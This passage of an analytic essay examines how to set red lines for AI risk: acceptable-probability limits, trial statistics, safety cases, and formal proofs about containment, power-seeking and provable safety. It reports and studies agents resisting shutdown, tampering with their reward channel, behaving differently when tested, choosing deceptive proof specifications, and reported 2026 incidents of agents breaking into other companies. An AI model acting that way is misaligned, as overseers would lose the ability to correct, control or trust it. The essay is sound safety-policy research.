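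*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a better filter. It points out that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But because there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. By this reasoning, people who propose a red line should have to describe a mechanism that others can check, step by step, from the experiment to the harm, before the size of the loss counts in their favour.

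Refusing all 1,000 experiments in the example would also mean losing $10 trillion in benefits. *B* is easy to underestimate because some experiments make other disasters less likely. If research into cyberattacks lowered the chance of a separate $100 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000, that would add $20 billion to *B* and triple the limit to 3 in 10,000.

On the other hand, *B* should include only what people would lose by choosing the best alternative. If better safeguards would remove the danger in a year, refusing the experiment today loses only the value of having the results a year earlier. If that is $500 million, the limit falls to 1 in 200,000. A temporary halt is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban on the same experiment.

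Developers also argue that abstaining is pointless if a rival will run the experiment anyway. The strength of this argument depends on how the harm would occur. If the danger is that a method for making a weapon becomes known, a second release adds little to the first, so a company that abstains after a rival's release gives up the benefit and prevents almost nothing. But if the danger is a laboratory accident, two laboratories that each run a 1 in 10,000 risk create a combined risk of about 2 in 10,000, and a company that abstains removes its own 1 in 10,000.

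Even in the first case, the argument justifies only the individual company. Koessler and her co-authors warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ten companies could each conclude that they were adding no risk while together creating all of it. This supports a rule that binds all ten and weakens the case for any one of them abstaining alone.

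### What clean trials can prove

A developer might hope to show that the risk is below the limit by running many trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, so it solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

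A hundred clean trials show only that the risk is probably below 3 per cent. To show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 82 years at one a day. Repeated trials are a reasonable test when failure is harmless, but they are dangerous when each failure is a catastrophe. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, anyone who set out to run 30,000 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe along the way.

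The formula also assumes that every trial resembles the situation that matters. Retraining in effect creates a new system, so the developer can't simply carry over the old trial count, and an agent that recognises tests may behave differently once released. Both problems make the real uncertainty larger than 3/*n*.

Aviation has a far stricter limit. Koessler and her co-authors report that in the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. To show this by trials alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers rely on calculation instead. If an aircraft has three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, and it can fly safely on any one of them, the chance that all three fail in the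 same hour is one in a billion.

Anyone applying this standard to AI must choose a unit as well as a number. Aviation counts flight-hours, while nuclear regulators count reactor-years. At one catastrophe per billion hours of operation, a company running a million copies of an AI system around the clock should expect one about every six weeks, because the copies together run for a billion hours in that time.

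### The chance that the calculation is wrong

During the Second World War, physicists faced an experiment they could not try out first. Some of those designing the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than fusion could release it, so any such reaction would die out. They went ahead with the first test in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

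A calculation like this gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe, *A* for the argument being sound and ¬*A* for its being unsound. The probability that people should care about is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so readers think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, they put the chance of catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is then about one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility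 of a mistake.

The chance of a serious flaw may well be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the theory, through the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or through the arithmetic.

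In 1954, designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the first atomic bomb, expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The mistake shows that experts who understand the physics and know the stakes are high can still leave something important out of a nuclear calculation. That doesn't make the earlier calculation about the atmosphere unsound, since a large enough margin of safety can absorb an error of this size.

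Physicists faced the same question in peacetime, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. They considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and stars that strangelets should have destroyed are still there. An influential analysis used this fact to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

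That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. People can only observe the universe from a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and arrived at an even lower bound, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk when the argument fails.

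Critics of the Large Hadron Collider worried mainly about black holes. In remarks at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The article objects that such a number lacks robustness, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than the stated chance of disaster.

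Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability, which makes it more persuasive. They argued that several physical theories predict that small black holes would decay quickly. If those theories were wrong, stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced some that got stuck in the Earth. If the black holes did not keep their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because several independent arguments are much less likely to all fail than any single one is to fail. They still wanted further work before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

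Accounting for uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower the estimated risk of a disaster, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own method is wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should ignore their correction, the estimate still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

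If a red line limits the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, a safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can still be good enough, provided that a flaw would leave less than a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the limit is one in a billion, the chance of disaster after a flaw would have to be below one in a million. Developers facing the stricter limit would need several independent arguments. They would also have less to work with than the physicists, who had well-tested theories and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. There is no comparable natural record for advanced AI agents.

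### Who has to produce the evidence

People who disagree about a risk this small will often lack the evidence to settle it, so whether an experiment goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. Without enough evidence, it would go ahead if critics had to show that it is dangerous, but not if developers had to show that it is safe. The two rules differ only when evidence is missing, which is normal for a capability that nobody has yet created.

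Other institutions assign the burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Mistakenly refusing an AI experiment forfeits its benefits, but mistakenly approving one may do vastly more harm, so Price thinks that people who want to set aside existential risks from AI must meet an exceedingly high standard.

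Price mainly discusses when to take a risk seriously, which doesn't settle when to forbid something. The *B*/*L* rule gives a different threshold for each decision. If a $10 million investigation could avert a $100 trillion loss, it is worth paying for once the chance of that loss exceeds 1 in 10 million. Refusing an experiment worth $10 billion to avert the same loss is justified only once the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. A risk between these two thresholds deserves an investigation but does not yet justify a ban.

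Another drawback of putting the burden of proof on critics is that they can't get the evidence they need, because developers control the systems, the computing power and the training records. A company can then improve its position by not looking for evidence of danger. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to investigate, but also a reason to produce reassuring results. If the rule demands certainty, neither critics nor developers can satisfy it.

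*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, and many British industries already require one. The paper recommends that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe. A company would then have to answer people whose job was to find flaws in its argument. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for risk assessments in general, with one team estimating the danger and another trying to demonstrate it.

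The burden can also shift during the process. Critics could first have to describe a credible mechanism and show that the possible loss is large enough to matter. Developers would then have to show that the probability is below the limit. Biologists have proposed a similar burden for anyone who wants to create mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image molecules, which they say nobody should create without compelling evidence of safety. Under such a procedure, an experiment is demonstrably too dangerous when critics have shown a credible way it could cause a catastrophe and nobody can show that the probability is low enough. Critics don't have to prove that the catastrophe is likely.

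### From acceptable risk to a limit on capability

A developer can test what a system is able to do, but the results don't directly give the probability of catastrophe. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Someone first sets the risk threshold, which is the probability and severity of harm that society will accept. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and a company whose system reaches it has to add safeguards or stop.

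An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and analysts believe that ten groups try each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding with existing tools. Their combined chance is already about 1 in 10,000, so the limit allows AI to double it, and the capability threshold is the point at which a system doubles each group's chance of success. Testers can look for this by comparing how well people do with and without the system. But if 100 groups try each year, the same limit allows an increase of only 10 per cent in each group's chance, so the capability threshold is much stricter for the same system.

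Koessler and her co-authors note that companies seem to have focused more on whether a capability *could* cause great harm than on how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since criminals may lack access to the system or society may have improved its defences. It can also lead companies to accept very different levels of risk in different fields without noticing. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths, makes those differences visible.

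Estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and her co-authors do not want a risk threshold to decide anything automatically. They want it to inform, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design, where regulators and companies set capability thresholds. They also worry that a firm limit would tempt companies to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate the risk of different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that none of them controls the final estimate.

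They would prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, because a company doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. For a company that would keep the whole $10 billion benefit and could lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, the limit is 1 in 100, a hundred times looser than the limit for society. Regulators don't agree on one number either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. This disagreement is partly about values, so better measurement won't remove it.

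### Showing that a system is unable to do harm

Once a capability threshold exists, the simplest way for a developer to meet its burden of proof is to argue that the system falls below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. A team of specialists lists the ways users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them. The team then designs easier tasks that anyone would have to be able to do to cause a catastrophe in those ways. If the system fails these tasks even after further training aimed at them, the developer concludes that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any of the listed ways.

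*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument as a series of red lines, with evidence that the system has not crossed each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the details for cyberattacks. It starts with the least demanding ways of causing serious harm, since a system that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. In one example, a person with technical training but no security expertise wants to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer gives the system hacking puzzles that require similar skills, and checks whether it could raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

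Inability arguments partly avoid the problem of rare events. A developer doesn't have to wait for 30,000 uneventful trials, because a system that repeatedly fails an easy task under favourable conditions probably can't do a harder one. But the conclusion depends on whether the specialists thought of the relevant plans. Clymer and colleagues accept that they are unlikely to think of all of them, particularly since users may later connect the system to new software that makes it more capable. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing may not cover unfamiliar kinds of attack, and rely on monitoring after release. Monitoring is of little use if a company has let people download the system, because it can't withdraw every copy.

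The method also requires a system to test, so it comes too late for a red line on training. It also stops working once the system succeeds at the dangerous task. A developer whose agents have broken into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can hardly argue that they are unable to do so. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the system will choose not to cause harm, and both are harder to show than inability.

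Goemans and colleagues deliberately don't put a number on the acceptable risk, because they think tying test results to a precise probability would suggest a rigour that the field did not yet have. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of a catastrophe that kills thousands or causes billions of dollars in damage, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. A qualitative limit reflects what the tests show more accurately, but it gives a company more room to interpret the result in its own favour.

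### What risk models still lack

The step from capability to probability remains the weakest part of the procedure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems with this step, drawn from a workshop of 22 experts. Engineers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can validate such a model without the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid. Analysts can check parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but this doesn't validate the final probability.

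Many risk models also assume that the steps leading to a disaster are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An attack with five steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, succeeds once in 100,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but about once in ten if a single underlying skill decides all five. AI capabilities tend to improve together, since a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and analysts have little data on most of them.

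Many current risk estimates may be lower bounds, because analysts can examine only some of the possible routes to disaster. A sound lower bound above the limit is enough to refuse an experiment, since the routes that analysts missed can only add to the risk. If the lower bound is below the limit, the experiment still can't be approved on that basis, because the missed routes may be the most dangerous. Approval requires an upper bound below the limit, which current methods struggle to supply. An estimate meant as a lower bound can also be too high if analysts overestimate the danger of the routes they study.

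The workshop participants expected the field to need several models with different assumptions. Agreement between the models would add some confidence, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most. Some participants thought that developers should build at least the basic models and that outside evaluators should then challenge them with independent information. They did not want the same organisation to advise a developer and later audit its work. They also discussed an international body, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would compare the results, but worried that governments and companies would press it to report lower risks.

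## What formal proof can and cannot establish about danger

Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that a mathematical proof would be a welcome substitute. A formal proof derives a statement from stated assumptions in steps that can each be checked. If the steps are right, the conclusion is as reliable as the assumptions. In a World Economic Forum article, Russell and his colleagues call formal proof the "gold standard" for ensuring properties of software, though they accept other kinds of evidence too.

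Researchers have tried to prove three things: that a capability is dangerous, that nobody can verify whether a system is safe, and that a particular system is safe. A proof of danger would be a direct reason to put a capability on a red-line list. A proof that safety is unverifiable would justify adding a capability to the list only if there were also a rule against running systems whose safety cannot be verified. A proof that a particular system is safe would exempt that system.

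### A program that finishes and then does harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can reliably detect harmful programs in advance. They build on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run for ever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input.

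Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program H can always correctly determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. A programmer could then write a program C, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text. If the answer is yes, C runs for ever, and if the answer is no, C stops. When C is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will finish, and finishes if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

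Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always determine, in a finite time, whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I to its end and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and does not if T runs for ever.
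4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T finishes on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

A perfect control program would have to run every harmless system and block every harmful one, so it would need a procedure that always distinguishes the two. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could contain a superintelligent machine, assuming that the machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They reach this conclusion even in what they call a best case, in which someone has already defined harm exactly.

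### What undecidability leaves open

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program. Someone may still find the right answer for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that now counts against their argument. A "busy beaver" is a very small abstract computer that does as much work as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify one. In 2016 mathematicians had exact results only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes the collaboration's computer-checked proof, which sorts 181,385,789 five-state machines into those that stop and those that do not.

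Mathematicians still don't know which six-state Turing machines halt, and some cases seem to depend on unsolved problems in number theory. Proof therefore reaches its practical limit at small sizes for programs that nobody designed to be understood. But engineers can prove properties of a program with thousands of lines if they wrote it with the proof in mind, so size is a poor guide to how hard a program is to inspect. This weakens the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, who infer from a superintelligent machine's much greater size that it would be harder still to inspect.

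The theorem also does not apply when a program's time or memory is limited, as it is on any real computer. If a computer cuts every program off after a billion steps, a tester can find out whether a program finishes in that time by running it in isolation until the cutoff. Similarly, a machine with finite memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop, and in principle a tester can always discover which. But checking every state can be impossible in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

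The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking harmful actions and allowing all others. This checker will block some harmless programs, but it never has to solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input.

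The point about language is weak. In 2009 engineers completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core they had written mostly in C, an ordinary general-purpose language. The point about inputs is much stronger, but it is about the difficulty of describing the world, which would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

Undecidability also doesn't imply danger. Someone could replace the harmful routine in HaltHarm with one that prints "hello", and the same four steps would show that no general test can tell whether a program will print "hello". Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be reasonable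 for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle this. Because the theorem applies equally to a phone app and a superintelligence, it gives a drafter no reason to ban one and allow the other.

Rice's theorem means that no automatic test can detect a listed capability in every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not know when superintelligent machines had arrived. But the theorem applies only to what a program does, so a regulator can still measure how much computing power went into making it. This is one advantage of limits on training inputs, despite their inaccuracy.

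### How far the impossibility results reach

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 limits, including undecidability, and sorts them by cause. Some are limits on what anyone can prove by deduction. Others arise because different inner workings can produce identical behaviour, or because a finite amount of experience fits many theories. The rest come from conflicts between desirable properties or from limited computing power.

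The survey is most useful for its careful notes on what researchers have established. The table gives the results most relevant to whether people could control an advanced system.

| Result | What it would rule out | How the survey qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Recognising every harmful program in advance | Proven, as a consequence of undecidability |
| Unpredictability | Precisely and consistently predicting the actions of a more intelligent system | The proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and imperfect but useful predictions remain possible |
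| Unexplainability | Explanations that are both fully accurate and understandable | Not proven; the argument treats an explanation as a proof |
| Uninterruptibility | Switching off an agent under certain conditions | Still open, with positive and negative results under different assumptions |
| Unsolvable reward corruption | Learning reliably when rewards may be false | Proven, but avoidable under simplifying assumptions and with enough cross-checking |
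| Uncontrollability | Staying safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it | Proven only for literal obedience, in degenerate cases |

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the main advocate of the claim about uncontrollability. His proof concerns an agent that takes every order literally and is given an order that refers to itself, such as "Disobey this order." Obeying that order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it, so no agent can obey every possible order. The survey, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, notes that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. Yet employers manage staff well without being able to enforce paradoxical orders. The proof shows that one idea of perfect control is incoherent, and the survey calls for more work on other kinds, such as control over a system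 that infers what people intend.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can obtain a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, because deductive systems have limits and because people do not fully know the basic rules of the physical world. They conclude that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. The second reason matters more for any particular system, because an engineer may prove a theorem about a program but can't prove that the theorem's assumptions hold in the world. A red line around everything without a 100 per cent guarantee would cover cars and medicines as well as AI, so the drafter has to decide what probability of safety is enough.

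### A theorem about seeking power

To prove that a capability is dangerous, a researcher has to make a claim about what systems with that capability would do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt. It studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

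Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V* is the most reward an agent can expect if it starts in state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

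Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in either forever, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With nine such states, its power would be 9/10.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Suppose that an agent can end up in room A, in room B or switched off, and that these outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the orders. In general, the theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, the larger of which contains a relabelled copy of the smaller.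 When rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Shutdown is usually modeled as a single outcome that the agent can't leave, while staying on keeps many others open. In Pac-Man, for example, one wrong turn leads straight to a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score. Turner and his co-authors infer that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

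### Where real systems depart from the theorem

The theorem assumes a finite world whose state the agent can see and an agent that acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems meet neither condition, since most real tasks involve hidden information and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner later narrowed the optimality gap by extending the result to many agents that are far from optimal, including ones that sample a few plans at random and pick the best.

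A more serious problem is that the theorem gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Most rearrangements of a chess program's rewards would favour arbitrary positions over winning, and nobody would train a program on those. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the example had two rooms and two distinct ways of being switched off, the agent would avoid shutdown in only half of the arrangements.

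The theorem also does not cover an agent's effect on other people, and Turner and colleagues did not know when an agent that gained power in their sense would take it from others. A robot that avoids breaking a vase counts as seeking power because it keeps its options open, but it threatens nobody. Turner has since criticised the paper for treating reward as a trained system's goal, an assumption he also disputes in Cohen's argument.

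Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems do not establish that AI would cause a catastrophe. Showing that power would help an agent achieve many goals does not show that the agent would pursue power, let alone that it would permanently disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

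Thorstad adds that a result that assumes nothing about designers proves at most that designers need to use some judgement. This is hard to answer, since the conclusion concerns systems that people will deliberately build. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't, when existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that understanding a moral judgement isn't the same as acting on it. The 2026 incidents illustrate the difference, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong.

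Thorstad wants advocates to argue for each missing step, which is reasonable if they aim to show that catastrophe is likely, but a red line requires less. If critics first have to describe a credible mechanism, the theorem helps, because it explains why an agent with no hostility and no survival instinct might resist shutdown. It can't be used to estimate how likely catastrophe is, because it measures a share of shuffled reward functions rather than a share of the systems people will build.

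### A proof about messages and what they mean

Cohen and colleagues (2022) claim more specifically that an idealised agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. In their camera example, the agent cannot tell whether its reward comes from the state of the world or from the number that reaches the lens.

By Bayes' rule, the agent's odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal its earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. While nobody interferes with the camera, this ratio is one, so the odds stay the same however many days pass. Covering the lens with a card can refute the hypothesis about the state of the world but not the one about the camera, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

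Whether the agent tries this depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 0.7 per step and gives the camera hypothesis a 1 per cent chance of being true. Trying the card means giving up one step's reward. If the hypothesis is true, the agent will gain 0.3 on every later step. Over a million steps the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 3,000, which is far more than the 0.7 it gives up. Over ten steps the expected gain is only 0.03, so the agent does better to keep working.

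This part of the argument is rigorous, but the conclusion that such an agent would endanger everyone is not proved in the same way. The full argument rests on six assumptions, of which the University of Oxford's summary mentions two. Several concern what an advanced agent is "likely" to do or what is "probably" possible. Current systems do not clearly satisfy these assumptions. Many stop learning when training ends, so during use they can't revise their model of where reward comes from.

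Besides imitators and agents that care only about the near future, Cohen and colleagues discuss risk-averse agents and quantilisation as possible ways to avoid the danger, though they have concerns about every approach. In quantilisation, an agent picks at random from the better options a person might have chosen, rather than seeking the very best.

### Proving that a system is safe

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that developers build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet requirements set by people. Their plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. A short, simple program can check each line, so people can accept a proof from an AI system that they neither trust nor understand. Tegmark and Omohundro would use AI to extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite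 it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its requirements. They also want hardware that runs code only if it has a valid proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

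For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerously low level, and the verifier would have to show that the pump's program achieves this for every patient the equations describe. But if the equations leave out alcohol, which can also lower blood sugar, a patient who has been drinking may collapse even though the proof is valid.

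The main objection to provable safety is that the world and the idea of harm are too complicated to specify formally. No set of equations predicts how millions of people will respond to a persuasive message, or whether a given new virus will spread between humans. Harm is just as hard to define. The World Economic Forum article accepts that even a rule against advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to state clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. For example, a chemistry lesson that is useless to one person might give another the missing step.

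Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities wherever scientists are unsure, just as an engineer designs a bridge for more weight than it will probably carry. A system with a narrow task also needs a much smaller world model than one that acts anywhere. The specification only has to exclude particular harms, not capture everything people value.

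The reply works best when the dangerous step crosses a boundary that engineers built. "This program never sends data to any address outside this list" is a precise claim, and proving it requires a model of computers but not of society. Such a proof could help contain a system under test. But it would have helped little in Anthropic's misconfigured 2026 evaluations if the configuration gave the models real targets, because a program can obey its list of permitted addresses even when someone has put the wrong addresses on it.

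The reply is much weaker for a general assistant with millions of users. Nobody has a specification that separates its harmful answers from its harmless ones, and current methods for verifying neural networks mostly work on small networks and narrow properties. Developers are therefore more likely to prove properties of the barriers around such a system than of the system itself.

### When AI writes the proofs

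Until recently, cost was reason enough to doubt provable safety. The original seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. Few companies would pay for that much work on software they planned to replace within months. The proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, worked correctly.

AI is removing much of this obstacle. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems have since started working on research problems. If they become equally good at proving things about software, developers may be able to verify far larger programs and redo the proofs whenever a program changes.

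But even when proofs are easier to produce, people still have to decide exactly what to prove. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof could begin, and those problems were already short and exact. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced a checked proof for a problem from a well-known collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct for the formal statement Aristotle was given, but mathematicians soon noticed that this statement was easier than the version of the question they most wanted answered.

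The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Programmers know to add this requirement for sorting, but nobody knows all the requirements for a system that gives advice on biology.

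The danger grows if an AI system writes both the specification and the proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that a system that explains its own decisions can choose, from many plausible explanations, one that makes a harmful decision look benign. A system can't mislead reviewers this way through the steps of a formal proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. But if it also chooses what to prove, an unhelpful or deceptive system could select a statement that sounds reassuring and guarantees very little. As proofs become easier to produce, reviewers will therefore need to spend more of their time on specifications.

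### Using proof in a red-line list

A theorem about danger can support a red-line entry only if someone also shows that real systems fit its assumptions. The drafter can use those assumptions to define what the entry covers. Cohen's argument, for example, applies to agents that keep learning about their goal from reward, plan over a long period and can affect how the reward reaches them. If a developer removes one of these features, the argument no longer applies, though the system may be dangerous for another reason. A ban on "power-seeking AI" based on Turner's theorem would go further than the theorem supports, and developers would not know from it what to change.

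Requiring a proof of safety is different because it needs no theorem about danger. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't run the experiment without the proof. The rule's effect depends on what the developer has to prove. If a regulator demands proof that a general-purpose system will never harm anyone, nobody can currently comply, so the rule amounts to a ban. High enough stakes may justify a ban, but the regulator then has to argue from those stakes, because a missing proof isn't evidence that a system is dangerous. If the regulator demands proof that a test environment blocks every connection except a few named ones, a capable developer might comply, and the rule becomes a condition for going ahead.

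Even a valid proof leaves the risk that the world model omits something important, and a better proof checker would not reduce that risk. The World Economic Forum article recommends built-in safeguards in case a safety argument fails. These help most if they do not depend on the same world model. A regulator should also have someone other than the developer write or approve the specification, because a company that chooses its own theorem can satisfy the rule by proving something easy.

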